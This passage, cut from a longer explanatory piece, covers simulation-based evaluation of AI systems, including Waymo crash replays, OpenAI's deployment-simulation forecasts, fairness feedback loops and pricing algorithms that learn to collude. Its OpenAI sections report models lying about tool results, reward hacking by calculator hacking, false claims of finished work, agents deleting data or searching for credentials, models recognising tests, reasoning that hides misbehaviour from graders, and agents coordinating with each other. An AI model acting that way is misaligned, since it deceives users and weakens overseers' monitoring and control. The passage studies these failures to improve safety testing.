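Police had reported that many of the drivers in these crashes were impaired, so outperforming them is not a high standard. A follow-up by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, compared the software with a model of a sober human whose eyes are always on the danger, a driver who "does not exist in the human population". It left out the three rear-end crashes and the 20 responder cases that the software had resolved without an emergency manoeuvre. In the remaining 16 conflicts, the software prevented 12 collisions and the model 10. The software cut the estimated risk of serious injury by 93 percent and the model by 84 percent.

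This comparison covers only the emergency. The model took over from Waymo's software when the conflict began, so it started with the software's speed and position, which usually helped. In one case, the model hit the other vehicle a little harder than the real driver had, because the software had been driving at the speed limit and the real driver slightly below it.

The two sets of results are paired, like the runs of A and B. The model crashed in two conflicts that the software avoided, and the reverse never happened, but two disagreements are too few to establish that the software prevents more collisions. The injury estimates are better evidence. They favoured the software in all six conflicts in which the model crashed, mainly because the software reacted earlier. But the model uses a single typical reaction time for each situation, and a quicker simulated human would have narrowed the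 gap.

### Crashes on real roads since then

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of the 58 expected from its human benchmark. It also reports 82 percent fewer crashes with any reported injury.

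An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), used a different method and fewer miles, and found smaller but still large reductions. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, the cars had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes, than human drivers. The overall rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to judge from written descriptions which crashes a reasonable person would have reported.

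Waymo's injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96 percent below the human benchmark, while front-to-rear crashes were only 48 percent below it. This pattern resembles the simulation's, where the software avoided most intersection crashes but could not prevent being hit from behind.

The resemblance does not extend to crashes in which another vehicle hits Waymo's car from behind. *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study, found that these happened 40 percent less often to Waymo's cars than to human-driven ones. The simulation had shown no benefit in such crashes, though it contained only three of them. A possible explanation is that a car that brakes smoothly surprises the driver behind it less often, an effect the simulation could not reproduce because its following drivers could not respond to anything.

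None of this confirms the 82 percent figure. Waymo's software has changed since February 2021, and most injury crashes are much less severe than the fatal ones in Chandler. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that measuring the effect on fatal crashes from road driving alone would take more than 10 billion miles, over 35 times the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026.

### Errors in the reconstruction

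A counterfactual is only as reliable as its reconstruction of the original case. Suppose we can infer from the damage only that the car in the invented crash hit the lorry at 6 to 9 metres per second. The driver's reaction time was then between 1.16 and 1.36 seconds. Had the car been travelling at 12 metres per second, it would have stopped in time with any reaction time in that range. At 13.5 metres per second, it would have stopped in time with the shortest reaction time but hit the lorry with the longest, so the evidence does not settle whether it would have crashed at that speed.

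Scanlon and colleagues used one reconstruction per crash, except when they didn't know when a traffic light had turned amber. In those cases, they tried several timings and reported the worst outcome. They also ran every case five times, and the results barely differed. The repeats tested for randomness in the software and the simulator, but not for mistakes in the police evidence, because all five runs started from the same reconstruction. The researchers acknowledge that the software only narrowly avoided some intersection crashes. They suggest varying the uncertain details and running each variant, which would give the probability of a crash instead of a single result.

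The main finding would probably hold despite this. The software avoided 20 of the 32 responder crashes without braking hard or swerving, which suggests that it often had time to spare. The results most likely to change are those for the 12 crashes that required an emergency manoeuvre and the four that the software mitigated.

### Holding the other driver fixed

The researchers call it conservative to assume that the other driver doesn't respond, because real drivers often brake before an impact. The assumption is reasonable for the last second or two of an encounter between two cars, but less safe in traffic, which the simulations mostly left out. A car that brakes hard to avoid one collision may cause another behind it. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a 2026 news report, says that a motorcyclist died in September 2025 after running into the back of a Waymo car,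 falling into the road and being hit by a passing car. A simulation without the passing car would have missed the second impact.

The assumption also conflicts with Pearl's method, which keeps the hidden circumstances fixed and recomputes everything that depends on the change. The other driver's attention, patience and reaction time are hidden circumstances. The decision to turn left is an action that may have depended on the oncoming car's speed, so a replay should recompute it instead of repeating the recorded turn. Scanlon and colleagues recognise that some drivers may have turned in front of the responder because it was speeding, so they might have acted differently, or cleared the junction safely, if Waymo's software had been driving instead. The problem grows with the length of the case, and it is worse in replayed chat conversations, where the user's later messages were replies to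 the old model.

The usual remedy is to simulate road users who react. Each simulated driver follows a model of human behaviour, so a driver waiting to turn judges the gap again when the oncoming car slows down. Waymo's attentive-driver model has some of the necessary parts, including a reaction time that depends on how quickly the danger becomes apparent, and limits on braking and steering taken from real near-crashes.

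Reactive drivers make longer reruns more credible, but they replace a simple assumption with a model whose errors may be harder to spot. Recordings of people reacting to one another are also imperfect evidence of how they will treat a driverless car, especially after months to adapt. It is sensible to run each case with both fixed and reactive road users. If the two runs disagree, the result depends mainly on the model of the other driver.

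### A sample chosen by human error

The Chandler study includes only cases in which human drivers failed to prevent a death. Testing only on past failures can make a new version look safer than it is, as the table of 10,000 seeds shows. If the company had tested version B only on the 200 seeds on which A failed, B would have succeeded on 60 of them and looked 30 percent safer. The test would have missed the 10 seeds on which only B failed. Even a version that failed 200 times overall, as often as A, would have looked 30 percent safer if it shared 140 of A's failures and added 60 of its own.

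Rerunning human crashes can therefore show which of them the software would have avoided, but not whether the software is safer overall. Waymo's announcement of the study, *Replaying real life*, argued that replacing the human driver could improve safety because 94 percent of crashes involve human error. This argument leaves out the errors a machine would add. The paper itself, however, states that an automated system may fail in ways that humans do not, and that Waymo looks for such failures by other methods, including billions of miles of general simulation.

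Some weaknesses are specific to machines. In May 2026, according to the same news report, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars operated around construction sites, although federal data showed no related incidents in Phoenix. Crash statistics from real roads are better evidence of such weaknesses, because they reflect the crashes a machine causes as well as those it prevents, but they can be collected only once the cars are in service.

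### How much of a counterfactual can be checked

Laudy proposes a theoretical framework for judging when to believe a simulated counterfactual. It can apply to any simulator and orders the possible checks into five levels.

| Level | What the analyst checks |
|---|---|
| 0 | Simulated outcomes have the same overall distribution as real ones, under each condition separately |
| 1 | They also match within subgroups |
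| 2 | The simulator predicts the observed outcome of each individual case |
| 3 | The simulated effect of the change matches the effect in a randomised trial or a credible substitute |
| 4 | Conclusions survive stress tests, such as different assumptions about how the two outcomes are linked |

Levels 0 to 2 compare the simulation with what actually happened, so they can only support a counterfactual if the simulation's accuracy carries over to the condition that did not occur. Laudy states this assumption explicitly and expects it to be weakest when the change is new to the simulator, as an untried AI model often is. Level 3 tests the assumption directly, but it requires real outcomes under both conditions, which an organisation rarely has before launch.

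Some results cannot be checked. Laudy describes two simulators that both match all the observable data and both give an average benefit of 1 point. In one, 87 percent of people benefit from the change, and in the other 61 percent do, because the simulators differ in how they link a person's outcome with the change to the same person's outcome without it. No real person experiences both outcomes, so no data can show which simulator is right. The 10 failures that B created did occur in the simulator and are worth investigating, but for the same reason nobody can confirm that the real number would be 10.

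The average effect is easier to test, but the standard is demanding. If each simulated failure rate is within ε of the real one, the difference between two versions can be wrong by up to 2ε. To be sure that B's 0.5-point advantage is real, the company would need both simulated failure rates to be within 0.25 points of the real ones. Pairing reduces the random error to 0.08 points, but it doesn't guarantee that the simulated rates are that close to the real ones. The 2ε limit is a worst case, since errors that affect both versions equally cancel out. Laudy reports no complete application of the framework and states that no simulator based on language models has yet passed all the framework's levels for a specific causal question.

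The framework also assumes that changing one individual's treatment does not affect the others, but systemic failures violate this assumption. In a fleet that shares remote operators, a car that asks for help less often shortens the wait for every other car. A counterfactual for the San Francisco power cut would therefore have to rerun the whole fleet in the same traffic and change only the confirmation rule.

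## Replaying past use through an unreleased model

Waymo's researchers replaced a human driver with their software and reran the crash. OpenAI does something similar with conversations. It takes a chat between a user and an earlier model, removes the model's last reply, and has an unreleased model write a new one. The company calls this deployment simulation and uses it to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and test it on four of OpenAI's releases.

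Developers usually test a new model on prompts written for testing, or on real prompts that earlier models handled badly. These tests can show that a model is capable of a failure, but they are a poor guide to how often it will happen, because ordinary users seldom send such prompts.

### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace model Y with model X. It draws user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and discards the rest. Model X then writes the next reply to each prefix, in a setting as close as possible to the real product, with tools such as web search.

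Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet. The researchers add anything important to their list and set up a grader for each item, which is a language model with fixed instructions for recognising that behaviour. The graders label all the replies. If they find hateful content in 25 of every 100,000, the researchers forecast the same rate for real replies from X. After the release, the same graders label a sample of real conversations with X, and the researchers compare the two rates.

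Freezing the graders prevents a change in the measurement from looking like a change in the model, but it doesn't make the graders accurate. A grader that misses half of all lies will do so both before and after release, so the forecast rate of lying can match the rate measured after release even though both are half their true values.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason in writing before they answer. Software first removed identifying information. The team included only users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with attached files, traffic from other companies' software, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The rates therefore cover ordinary ChatGPT use but not most of the settings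 in which a business would run an agent.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The main test covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are types of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine concern the model's own conduct, and most are forms of deception, such as claiming that unfinished work is complete.

The team filed its first forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. It tested these new forecasts, which it could not have fitted to the results because no one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered without mentioning that the team revised them after the release.

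The researchers compared their method with two that need fewer resources. One uses Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that OpenAI selected because they had caused trouble before and that the company already uses in launch decisions. The other assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one.

The comparison with the selected prompts covers nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the selected prompts in 7. Part of the gap comes from the researchers counting ties as misses. Three of the six misses for the selected prompts concern extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the results showed no change between releases. In the other ten cases, deployment simulation was right in nine and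 the selected prompts in seven. The ties still reflect a real weakness in the selected prompts, because they did not detect the change in the real rate of extremist replies in any of the three releases.

The figure of 12 out of 13 covers only rates that changed by a factor of 1.5, which OpenAI could identify only after the release. The full set of 27 cases is closer to what a developer faces before a release. Across those, the method was right in 20 cases and the selected prompts were right in 16.

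Predicting the size of a rate is harder than predicting whether it will rise or fall. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or 7. Across three releases, forecasts and outcomes have a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others, so any method that preserves their order will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for simply assuming no change, and both have a median error of about 1.5-fold.

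The two differ more in individual categories. The rates below are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's best result is its forecast of how often the model would lie about tools, by misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result. This behaviour became three times as common, almost exactly as the replay predicted. The replay also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would halve, but it rose.

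These successes and failures roughly cancelled out on the score the team had registered in advance. The method beat the assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would conventionally count as evidence that it was better). Lying about tools, fabricated facts and calculator hacking largely determined that average. The method had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Williams and colleagues attribute this to a fixed bias in their simulation, which reduces accuracy most when the real rate has changed little.

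The advantage over the selected prompts is also uncertain. The final analysis gives p = 0.047, but the team corrected an error in the competing estimates after seeing the outcomes and warns against treating the result as confirmation. The March forecasts, the only ones the team completed before the release, gave p = 0.13. So far, the method seems better than selected prompts at detecting large changes, but no better overall than assuming nothing changes.

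### A 21-fold error

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking. In this behavior, the model uses ChatGPT's web browser tool to do arithmetic but acts as though it had searched the web, so the user may believe the answer came from a source. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means earning a good score in training by a trick the trainers did not intend. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1.

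The researchers count calculator hacking as a success for the audit. The automated audit flagged it when they later replayed conversations through GPT-5.1, so they would have found it before release. They call this limited evidence because it covers a single, fairly common behaviour that they already knew about. For GPT-5.4, the audit found nothing new in about 700,000 real conversations. Assuming that the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times, they conclude that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred in more than about 0.003 percent of replies.

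Yet for GPT-5.4, the replay predicted that calculator hacking would nearly vanish, but it tripled. The forecast was about 21 times too low, while a forecast of no change would have been about 3 times too low.

To find out where such errors come from, the team changed one thing at a time. It first replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4 and compared the result with what the model had originally done. The model and the users were the same, so any systematic difference had to come from an imperfect copy of the product. The team then compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies to its own users with its simulated replies to GPT-5.2's users. This second difference measures how much people's use had changed between the two models.

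The imperfect copy accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect one, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect that their software for generating replies differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this. That is encouraging, since engineers can repair a simulator but can't stop users from changing. However, the evidence that changes in use have little effect comes from successive versions of one chatbot, a few months apart. A release that lets people do something entirely new could lead to conversations that no earlier user had.

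For the typical category, the rates varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next. Updates to the instructions OpenAI gives its models may explain some of the weekly variation. The team now thinks it should have used only the most recent conversations.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying a chat often requires only the conversation, but replaying a coding agent's task also requires the results of its tool calls. The agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs and send network requests, and each result affects what it does next. The files have usually changed since the original task, and an unreleased model with access to the live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

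One way around this is to have a second language model produce the tools' responses. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan et al., 2023) introduced this approach with a system called ToolEmu. When the agent tries to read an inbox or transfer money, the second model writes a plausible result, so nobody has to build the tool and no real money moves. But the second model has to invent whatever it doesn't know.

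Williams and colleagues reduced the amount of invention. They took about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex running on GPT-5.4, and replayed the last stage of each with GPT-5.5. The model that simulated the tools had four aids:

- the record of the original task, so that an identical command could return the original result, including a network failure;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where the simulator could run commands;
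- a searchable database of tool calls and responses from other conversations;
- permission to read from network services, but not to change anything on them.

A judge model was then given the shared beginning of a task with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6 percent of the time without the aids and 49.5 percent of the time with all four, where guessing would give 50 percent. Each aid helped separately, and the gains added up. The likely reason is that, with the aids, much of what the simulator returned was real output from real code, which left less invented material for the judge to detect.

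This result depends on the judge, which ran on the same model as the simulator, GPT-5.4. The team had also tuned the instructions for both over eight rounds. The aids help least when the new model acts differently from the old one, because the original record then contains no matching result. Accuracy matters most in those cases for a safety test. More reassuringly, when the team separately replayed GPT-5.4's tasks through GPT-5.4 itself, the simulated rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones.

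### Public conversations and outside auditors

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's conversations, so outsiders can't repeat the method exactly. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat as a public substitute. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, from people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had recent models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations.

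Forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Calculator hacking appeared in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although the models people were talking to in 2023 didn't do it. This supports the premise of replay that old conversations can bring out a new model's faults.

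The substitute works much less well for agent-related behaviour, such as misreporting finished work. Sheahan and Carroll put the errors in those six categories at about 37 times those elsewhere. About two thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample have no more than two user messages, and 3 percent contain only a greeting.

Outside auditors also can't normally read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Williams and colleagues found that hiding this reasoning from the graders raised the average error for misaligned conduct from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference may be due to chance. In Sheahan and Carroll's larger set of models, hiding it roughly tripled errors for concealed uncertainty, as one would expect, since the reasoning may reveal uncertainty that the answer leaves out.

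An auditor could therefore use WildChat to estimate how often common chat failures occur, to within a factor of a few, and to compare models roughly. Doing so before a release would still require access to the unreleased model. OpenAI could calculate the 2.44-fold figure only by checking against private data, so an auditor testing another company's model would not know the estimate's error. Sheahan and Carroll compared 15 models from four companies using an OpenAI model as the judge, which they acknowledge may favour models from its own family. The ranking hardly changed when they switched judges, but the second judge was also an OpenAI model.

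### Whether the model can tell

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, and replaying real conversations removes many of the clues that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave complete conversations with GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was real use or a test. It classified 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99 to 100 percent of items from six groups of traditional evaluations. The clues were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

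The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought for explicit remarks about being tested for alignment. Such remarks appeared in 0.018 percent of real conversations, 0.007 percent of replayed ones, and 1.2 and 26.8 percent of samples from the two groups of alignment tests. For ordinary chat, replay seems to solve most of this problem. OpenAI's later use of the method gives less reassuring evidence for coding agents.

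### In system cards since June

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on safety testing, with each major model. For its April 2026 card, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 conversations through GPT-5.5. In July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicted that Sol, the largest of three new models, would produce about 40 percent more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 (0.07 percent of replies, up from 0.05 percent) and about 30 percent fewer false claims of finished work.

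For these forecasts, OpenAI compared two simulations, which cancels errors that affect both models equally. It also tested the repaired simulator by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations through GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned conduct, where several errors were too large to be noise.

The last step of the method, checking the forecast after release, has gone less well. OpenAI said it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the simulation had changed too much, and promised to prioritize such checks in future cards. It did report one partial check. The replay of coding tasks had predicted that Sol would more often take actions to which a reasonable user would strongly object, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI then monitored use by its own staff and found an increase of similar size.

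In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applied the method to 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for such serious actions, 53 percent fewer than the 73 Sol received on the same tasks. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. But Astra searched for login credentials more often than Sol.

Test awareness makes the fall hard to interpret. Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original traffic. OpenAI gives less weight to the last figure because several models produced that traffic. It relies more on the judge test, in which Sol mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6 percent of the time. OpenAI also reports that the fall was still about 57 percent after excluding every task in which either model mentioned a test, though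 this only removes awareness that a model put into words.

The graders have the same limitation, since they decide whether an action was misaligned largely by reading the chain of thought. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. The graders could therefore have flagged fewer actions partly because they missed some misbehaviour. According to the news site Transformer, Tomek Korbak, a core contributor to the original paper, said he was "deeply worried" about this trend. The lower count is evidence that Astra behaves better on such tasks, but it would be stronger evidence if Astra's reasoning were easier to read.

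### One reply at a time

Deployment simulation regenerates only one turn of each conversation. In a chat, the user never sees the new reply, so no user can object to it, trust it too much or learn to exploit it. The earlier turns also contain the old model's replies, so the new model continues from a point it might never have reached itself.

Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. This is a reasonable basis for keeping the method simple when the goal is a rate per reply, but it provides little evidence about harm that takes weeks to develop. One of the 20 categories is emotional reliance, in which a model encourages a user to depend on it. The forecast was 10.6 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 32.1. The forecast could have been too low because the simulation copied the product imperfectly,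 or because users grew closer to the new model than to the old one.

Each replay also runs separately, so the replayed coding agents never interact or compete for anything. The method would forecast the same 1 percent failure rate for both fleets of 1,000 agents described earlier, one with independent agents and the other with identical ones, because it counts failures without measuring whether they happen together. Each replay starts from the code as it was at the time of the original task, so damage from one replay doesn't carry over to the next. If each agent on a team left a small fault in a shared program, the faults would accumulate only in real use.

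The number of conversations also limits how rare a behaviour the experiments can measure. OpenAI does not expect them to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and it continues to use adversarial tests for rare, severe failures. It has begun to build separate evaluations for contact between agents. These draw on an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's agents, each with its own task, found one another and coordinated their actions.

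## Feedback loops found in simulated markets and populations

A feedback loop exists when a system's output changes how people or rival systems behave, and their changed behaviour becomes part of the system's later input. Replaying an old conversation can't capture this loop because it leaves out what the user would do next. That hardly matters for a single reply, but many systems act on the same people or competitors repeatedly.

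Suppose a retailer replaces its refund desk with an AI assistant that immediately pays any claim under $20. The retailer tests the assistant on last year's records, which contain 1,000 such claims a month, 50 of them false, so it expects 50 wrong payments a month. After launch, customers learn that small claims always succeed, and false claims rise to 400 a month. No test on the old records, however large, could have shown this increase, because those records don't include the claims customers file in response to the assistant's decisions.

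### From the Lucas critique to performative prediction

The general argument is known as the Lucas critique, after the economist Robert Lucas, who made it in 1976 about the statistical models that governments used to compare policies. These models extrapolated from past patterns, such as the way unemployment moved with inflation. Lucas objected that the patterns reflected decisions people had made under the old policy, and that people would decide differently under a new one.

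*Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the subject, traces this worry back before Lucas to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it was meant to predict. Other scholars replied that a forecast can still come true. If the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, some forecast will in principle equal the outcome it causes.

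In machine learning, a prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts. D(θ) denotes the cases that arise once a model with settings θ is in use. An ordinary test measures the new model's errors on cases collected under the old one, D(θ_old), but the errors that will affect the deployer are those on D(θ_new). *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a two-step cycle in which developers optimise a model and its deployment then shifts the data.

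Retraining on the new data sometimes solves the problem. Suppose an app forecasts f cars per minute on a bridge, and drivers avoid the bridge when the forecast is high, so that 100 − 0.5f cars come. A forecast of 60 brings 70 cars. After retraining, the app forecasts 70 and 65 cars come. The errors keep shrinking until the forecast settles at 66.7, which comes true. If drivers react more strongly, so that 160 − 1.4f cars come, a forecast of 66.7 would also come true, but retraining never reaches it. The forecasts go from 60 to 76, 54 and 85, each further from 66.7 than the last. How strongly drivers will react can't be estimated from traffic counts taken before the app existed.

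### Fair lending over many rounds

A bank's forecast can help cause the outcome it predicts. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) explains that a client's predicted risk of default determines their interest rate, which then affects their finances. A client who looks risky pays a higher rate and may default because of it, which makes the forecast look accurate.

Fairness rules can start a slower feedback loop. Suppose group A has 80 strong and 20 weak loan applicants, and group B has 20 strong and 80 weak. Strong applicants repay with probability 0.9 and weak ones with probability 0.6. The bank profits from strong applicants and loses a little on weak ones, so without a fairness rule it lends only to strong applicants. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points, and defaulting lowers it by 100. On average, a loan raises a strong borrower's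 score by 35 points and lowers a weak borrower's by 10.

A regulator now requires "equal opportunity," meaning that among applicants who would repay, the same share must get loans in each group. In group A, 84 applicants would repay, and 72 of them, or 86 percent, are strong and get loans. To reach 86 percent in group B, the bank must also lend to about 64 of the weak applicants.

| | Loans to group B | Average score change, A | Average score change, B | Gap grows by |
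|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 20 | +28.0 | +7.0 | 21.0 |
| Equal opportunity | 84 | +28.0 | +0.6 | 27.4 |

A test on one round of applications would show that the bank treats applicants who will repay their loans the same way in both groups. Scores affect who can borrow in later rounds, but the test would not show that the gap in scores grows faster under the rule.

*Fairness Is Not Static* (D'Amour et al., 2020) simulated bank loans, college admissions and the allocation of attention among places where incidents occur. It used Google's *ML-fairness-gym*, a set of software components for simulating the long-run effects of automated decisions. In the lending simulation, credit scores rose after repayment and fell after default. A lender that satisfied equal opportunity at every step gave the disadvantaged group more loans than a profit-maximising lender did, but it also left a wider gap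 in credit scores between the groups.

Decisions that satisfied the rule at every step did not satisfy it over the whole simulation. For example, suppose a bank lends to 50 percent of future repayers from each group in one year and to 80 percent in the next. If group A has 100 future repayers in the first year and 300 in the second, while group B has 300 and then 100, the bank lends to 72.5 percent of A's future repayers over the two years and 57.5 percent of B's.

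These results undermine what *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2019) calls conventional wisdom, that fairness criteria promote the long-term well-being of the groups they are meant to protect, but they don't establish that such criteria usually do harm. Loans have value even if scores fall, and the direction of the effect depends on the simulation's inputs. In the invented example, if a default lowered a borrower's score by 50 points instead of 100, group B's average score would rise by 14 points with the rule and by 8 without it. The simulation shows that the default penalty is the number to measure before adopting the rule.

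In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulate applicants who stop applying after repeated unjust denials or after seeing what happens to their peers. A bank's records could improve if it drove people away like this, because they would no longer include the applicants it treated worst.

### Recommendations that narrow what users see

A recommender system can narrow a user's feed even if the user has no preference. Suppose someone likes news and music equally and clicks on the same fraction of each. The system starts with one click counted for each topic, then shows topics in proportion to past clicks. Whichever topic gains an early lead appears more often and collects more clicks. In this model, known as Pólya's urn, the long-run share of music is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100 percent, so about one user in five ends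 up with a feed that is at least 90 percent one topic. The click log would seem to justify the system's choices, because someone who sees nine songs for every news story also clicks on the two in about that ratio.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated users choosing among recommended items and a system that retrained on their choices. Users' behaviour became more alike than their tastes warranted, without making them better off. Real users may get bored or find things elsewhere, which would weaken this feedback loop, so such a simulation can show that the effect is possible but not how large it is on a particular platform.

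### Two algorithms that learned to keep prices high

The lending and recommender simulations depend on assumptions about human behaviour. Simulations of competing pricing algorithms can partly avoid this problem because they can run the same kind of software that companies use. These simulations have also produced the strongest example of a risk that appeared first in simulation.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates two firms that sell similar products, each costing 1 to make. If each firm considered only its profit in the current period, both would charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist owning both would charge about 1.92. In each period, each firm's algorithm picks one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, and a standard demand formula determines the sales.

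The algorithms use Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each keeps a table of estimated long-run profits, with an entry for every price it could charge after every pair of prices in the previous period, or 15 × 225 = 3,375 entries. After each period, it updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + 0.95 × best estimate for the next period)

Here α sets the speed of learning, and 0.95 is the weight on future profit. At first the algorithm picks prices at random, but over time it increasingly picks the price with the highest estimate. The algorithms had no instruction to cooperate and could communicate only through prices.

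Average profits ended between 0.7 and 0.9 across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, on a scale where 0 is competitive profits and 1 is monopoly profits. High prices alone do not prove collusion, since badly trained algorithms might also charge too much. The researchers therefore looked closely at one combination, where the average was 0.85. They forced one algorithm in each trained pair to cut its price for a single period and observed what happened next.

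In a typical case, both firms were charging 1.78 before one firm's algorithm was forced to cut its price. In the next period, the other algorithm cut its price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first firm's discounted profits by 3 to 4 percent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. Economists call the other algorithm's response punishment, although the algorithm only looks up the highest-rated price in its table after a rival's cut.

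Two further tests support this reading. Punishment can't deter an algorithm that gives future profit little weight, and the profit measure fell to 0.16 when the researchers lowered that weight from 0.95 to 0.35. The measure was also low when the algorithms could not remember past prices, which makes punishment impossible. The effect weakened but persisted with more firms, with the profit measure at 0.64 for three and 0.56 for four.

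### Whether the learning is too slow to matter

At mid-range settings, the algorithms took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. That is about eight years if a firm reconsiders its price every five minutes, or 97 years if it does so every hour. Critics also pointed out that competitors could exploit such an algorithm while it was still learning.

Calvano and colleagues acknowledged the problem but replied that prices begin to rise long before learning ends, and that a firm could train its algorithm in simulation before using it. To test the second idea, they paired trained algorithms with new partners. The profit measure dropped from 0.85 to about 0.2, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though not quite to the old level. Training in advance would therefore shorten the delay but not remove it.

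The result may also be specific to Q-learning. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) matched seven other learning algorithms against one another and themselves in a market where the cheaper of two identical products takes all the sales. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings ended near the competitive price. Calvano and colleagues had found a profit measure above 0.77 for identical products, so the difference probably comes more from the algorithms than from the market. Many of the seven do not estimate how today's price will affect a rival's later prices. A company therefore can't infer from the Q-learning result what its own pricing software would do.

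### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used the country's public record of petrol prices to study what followed. They did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for stations where several aspects of pricing, such as the number of changes per day and the speed of response to rivals, shifted abruptly within four weeks. Most of these shifts occurred in mid-2017.

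Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profit, such as having better managers. To account for this, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that headquarters influences adoption but doesn't respond to conditions at one station. In a 2021 version of the study, Assad and colleagues estimated that adoption raised margins by about 9 percent. Margins did not change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode. Where two stations competed, margins rose by 38 percent if both adopted and did not change if only one did.

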